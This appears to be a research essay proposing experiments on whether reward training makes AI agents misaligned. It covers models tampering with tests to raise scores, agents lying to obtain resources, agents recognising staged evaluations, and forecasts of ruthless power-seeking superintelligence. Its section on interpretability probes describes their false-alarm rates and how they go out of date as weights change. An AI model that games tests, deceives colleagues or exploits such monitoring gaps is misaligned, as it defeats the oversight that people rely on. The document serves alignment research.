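Researchers have already run parts of this test. The o3 study followed one model through a long run of reward training without safety training, and Khursheed and colleagues mixed character training with reward for 120 steps. Researchers could run the full grid on open models now, but only the largest companies could run it at the scale of leading agents.

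### Giving different models the same reward training

If pretraining on human text restrains a model, models pretrained on different text should still behave differently after identical reward training. If reward training mostly determines behavior instead, the models should behave more alike as it continues. The cleanest test would use several models with the same architecture and the same amount of pretraining. One might be pretrained on more text about people who stay honest when cheating would benefit them, another on less of it, and a third only on text from before 1931. All would then go through reward training with the same tasks, graders and opportunities to cheat.

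The evidence so far favours a lasting influence of pretraining on abilities. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports an experiment with versions of a 1-billion-weight model pretrained on between 10 and 200 billion tokens. After the same demonstrations and reward training in mathematics, the versions that had been better at predicting text also solved more problems. This link grew stronger with more reward training, so the influence of pretraining had not faded over the range tested. However, the experiment measured mathematical skill, and honesty may not last in the same way.

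ricdomolm's models hint at the opposite. The web-trained twin solved 5.75 percent of the programming problems after the same training as Talkie, which had solved 4.48 percent. Variation between runs might explain a gap that small, even though only the twin had seen code in pretraining. But both models were so weak at the task that a real difference would be hard to see. Someone could now give the same two models reward training and watch whether they tamper with the tests.

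Talkie would also be interesting here because it was trained on almost nothing about modern AI. If it learned to please its grader, stories about scheming chatbots could not be the cause. It would still have had some exposure to the idea of machines turning on people, since Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, in which robots destroy humanity, appeared in English in 1923.

Researchers might also want to test a model with no human-imitation prior. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) shows how close they can get. Its models skipped pretraining and learned directly from worked solutions in mathematics or programming. They wrote coherent reasoning, but models trained in one subject failed at the other. The worked solutions are also language, so some imitation remains. And a network trained only on competition mathematics has no concept of a colleague it could deceive, so it is a poor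 comparison for studying conduct.

The main confound in these tests is that pretraining changes ability as well as character. A model might refrain from tampering because it is honest or because it fails to identify tampering as an option. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by asking each model, in a different setting, to list ways of raising the score.

### A long closed run

The remaining test is a small version of Byrnes's sealed box. A group of agents would spend months inventing mathematics without new human text, and retrain their weights on the results. They could use a proof-checker to find out which proofs were valid. Researchers could count how many of the agents' own definitions later proofs relied on, and measure how long the chains of such definitions grew, to see whether the agents were building a new field.

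Separate groups would differ in how they chose what to train on:

- everything they wrote, without selection
- whatever they judged to be correct
- whatever passed the proof-checker and led to further results
- the same, but with regular character training

The group without selection is a control. As a reader of *interview with steven byrnes on his mainline takeoff* pointed out, a model already predicts its own ordinary output as well as possible, so with enough samples and ideal training, learning from that output would not change the model. Any change in this group would come from noise in the training, and researchers could subtract it from the changes in the other groups.

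Byrnes expects the agents that rely on their own judgement to get worse, but he allows that the method might work a little at first, so a few weeks of improvement would not refute him. If the proof-checked agents did build new fields, the unfavourable forecast is that their restraint would fade as that knowledge grew, and the favourable one is that it would last, at least in the group with character training.

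At intervals, researchers would freeze copies of the agents, test them and discard them. In one test, a copy might need computing time that a simulated colleague had reserved, and be able to get it by lying. Each test should start with an empty context window, because researchers could otherwise mistake the effect of earlier conversation for a change in the weights. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 434*, describes research in which language models changed their stated beliefs and behaviour over a single conversation.

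Nobody has run this test for nearly long enough, although Absolute Zero's 200 steps of self-training were a start. A large company could run it for a few months. That would still be far shorter than the centuries in the thought experiment, so a good result would be weaker evidence than a bad one.

### What internal activity can reveal about goals

An agent that has learned for months may recognise every staged temptation, so researchers would also want to read its internal states. Even an imperfect reading would help. Take the earlier case in which a misaligned agent passes 70 percent of the time. Suppose a probe catches half of the misaligned agents that pass, and wrongly flags 5 percent of the aligned ones. An agent that passes both checks then raises the favourable forecast to

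(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.50) = 68 percent

instead of 53 percent.

Current methods can detect some concepts in a model's activity but cannot produce a reliable list of its goals. A probe can show that a model is representing its grader, but not whether the model wants to please the grader, worries about it or is merely aware of it. Suppressing the representation and watching what changes gives better evidence, as Anthropic found with Claude Fable 5, but it shows only that the model used the information.

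Rare goals are also hard to detect. Suppose one episode in 1,000 involves a plan to deceive, and a probe flags 95 percent of those episodes but also 1 percent of innocent ones. In a million episodes, it would flag 950 with real plans and 9,990 innocent ones, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false. Researchers could still learn something if the total number of alarms rose between January and October.

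That comparison works only if the probe stays accurate as the agent learns. An agent that retrains its weights may store the same thought differently, so if the probe detects nothing in October, either the agent is honest or the probe no longer works. Researchers could check by training a known bad goal into a spare copy of the agent at each interval and seeing whether the probe detects it. This check would not cover goals that involve concepts the agent invented, because researchers would not know what goal to train into the copy.

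### The predictions side by side

Byrnes made the predictions about frozen weights and about agents that judge their own work. The others follow from each side's arguments, but no one has committed to them.

| Test | Favourable forecast | Unfavourable forecast | Main confound | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New field from textbooks | Frozen weights may be enough after suitable reward training | Frozen weights fail; training the weights helps | Weak models and leaked text | Feasible on a small scale; partly run |
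| More reward training | Misconduct levels off with a modest share of character training | Misconduct keeps rising, or the share needed keeps growing | More reward training also brings more flawed tasks | Feasible with open models; partly run |
| Same reward, different pretraining | Differences in conduct last | Conduct becomes more alike | Pretraining also changes ability | Feasible now; run mainly for abilities |
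| Long closed run | Restraint lasts, at least with character training | Agents get worse without an outside check; with one, restraint fades | Agents recognise tests, and probes go out of date | Only short versions run |

The textbook test bears less directly on the forecasts than the other tests do. Byrnes could be wrong about frozen weights and still be right that agents trained on outcomes become ruthless. Even if he is right about frozen weights, character training might preserve an agent's restraint while its weights change.

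### What would change the forecasters' minds

Friendly behaviour by today's coding agents has not changed Byrnes's mind, and he acknowledged that his view of their abilities is hard to test. In the interview, he said he used to claim that language models would plateau, but dropped the word because they could keep improving in some ways, as chess programs do, without ever matching the brain in others. He added that if he had been forced to guess earlier, he would probably have been surprised by how much they can now do. Anyone testing his view should therefore agree with him beforehand on which abilities count.

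A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* separates Byrnes's prediction that language models with reward training will not reach superintelligence from his prediction that they would not be safe if they did. Agents that kept creating new knowledge by training on their own conclusions would contradict only the first prediction. Byrnes said of self-training that people would find out "one way or the other soon enough". A very capable and ruthless hybrid agent would also refute only the first prediction, while an equally capable one that stayed decent would count against both.

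Alex agreed that if no possible text could explain linear algebra to a model well enough for it to make continued progress, the model could not learn the subject in context. Showing this would settle the narrower dispute about learning in context. By the end of the exchange, Alex was slightly less confident that such a text exists.

Of the four tests, increasing the amount of reward training would most directly address Hubinger's worry about long tasks, provided the tasks were long enough for gathering power to be useful.
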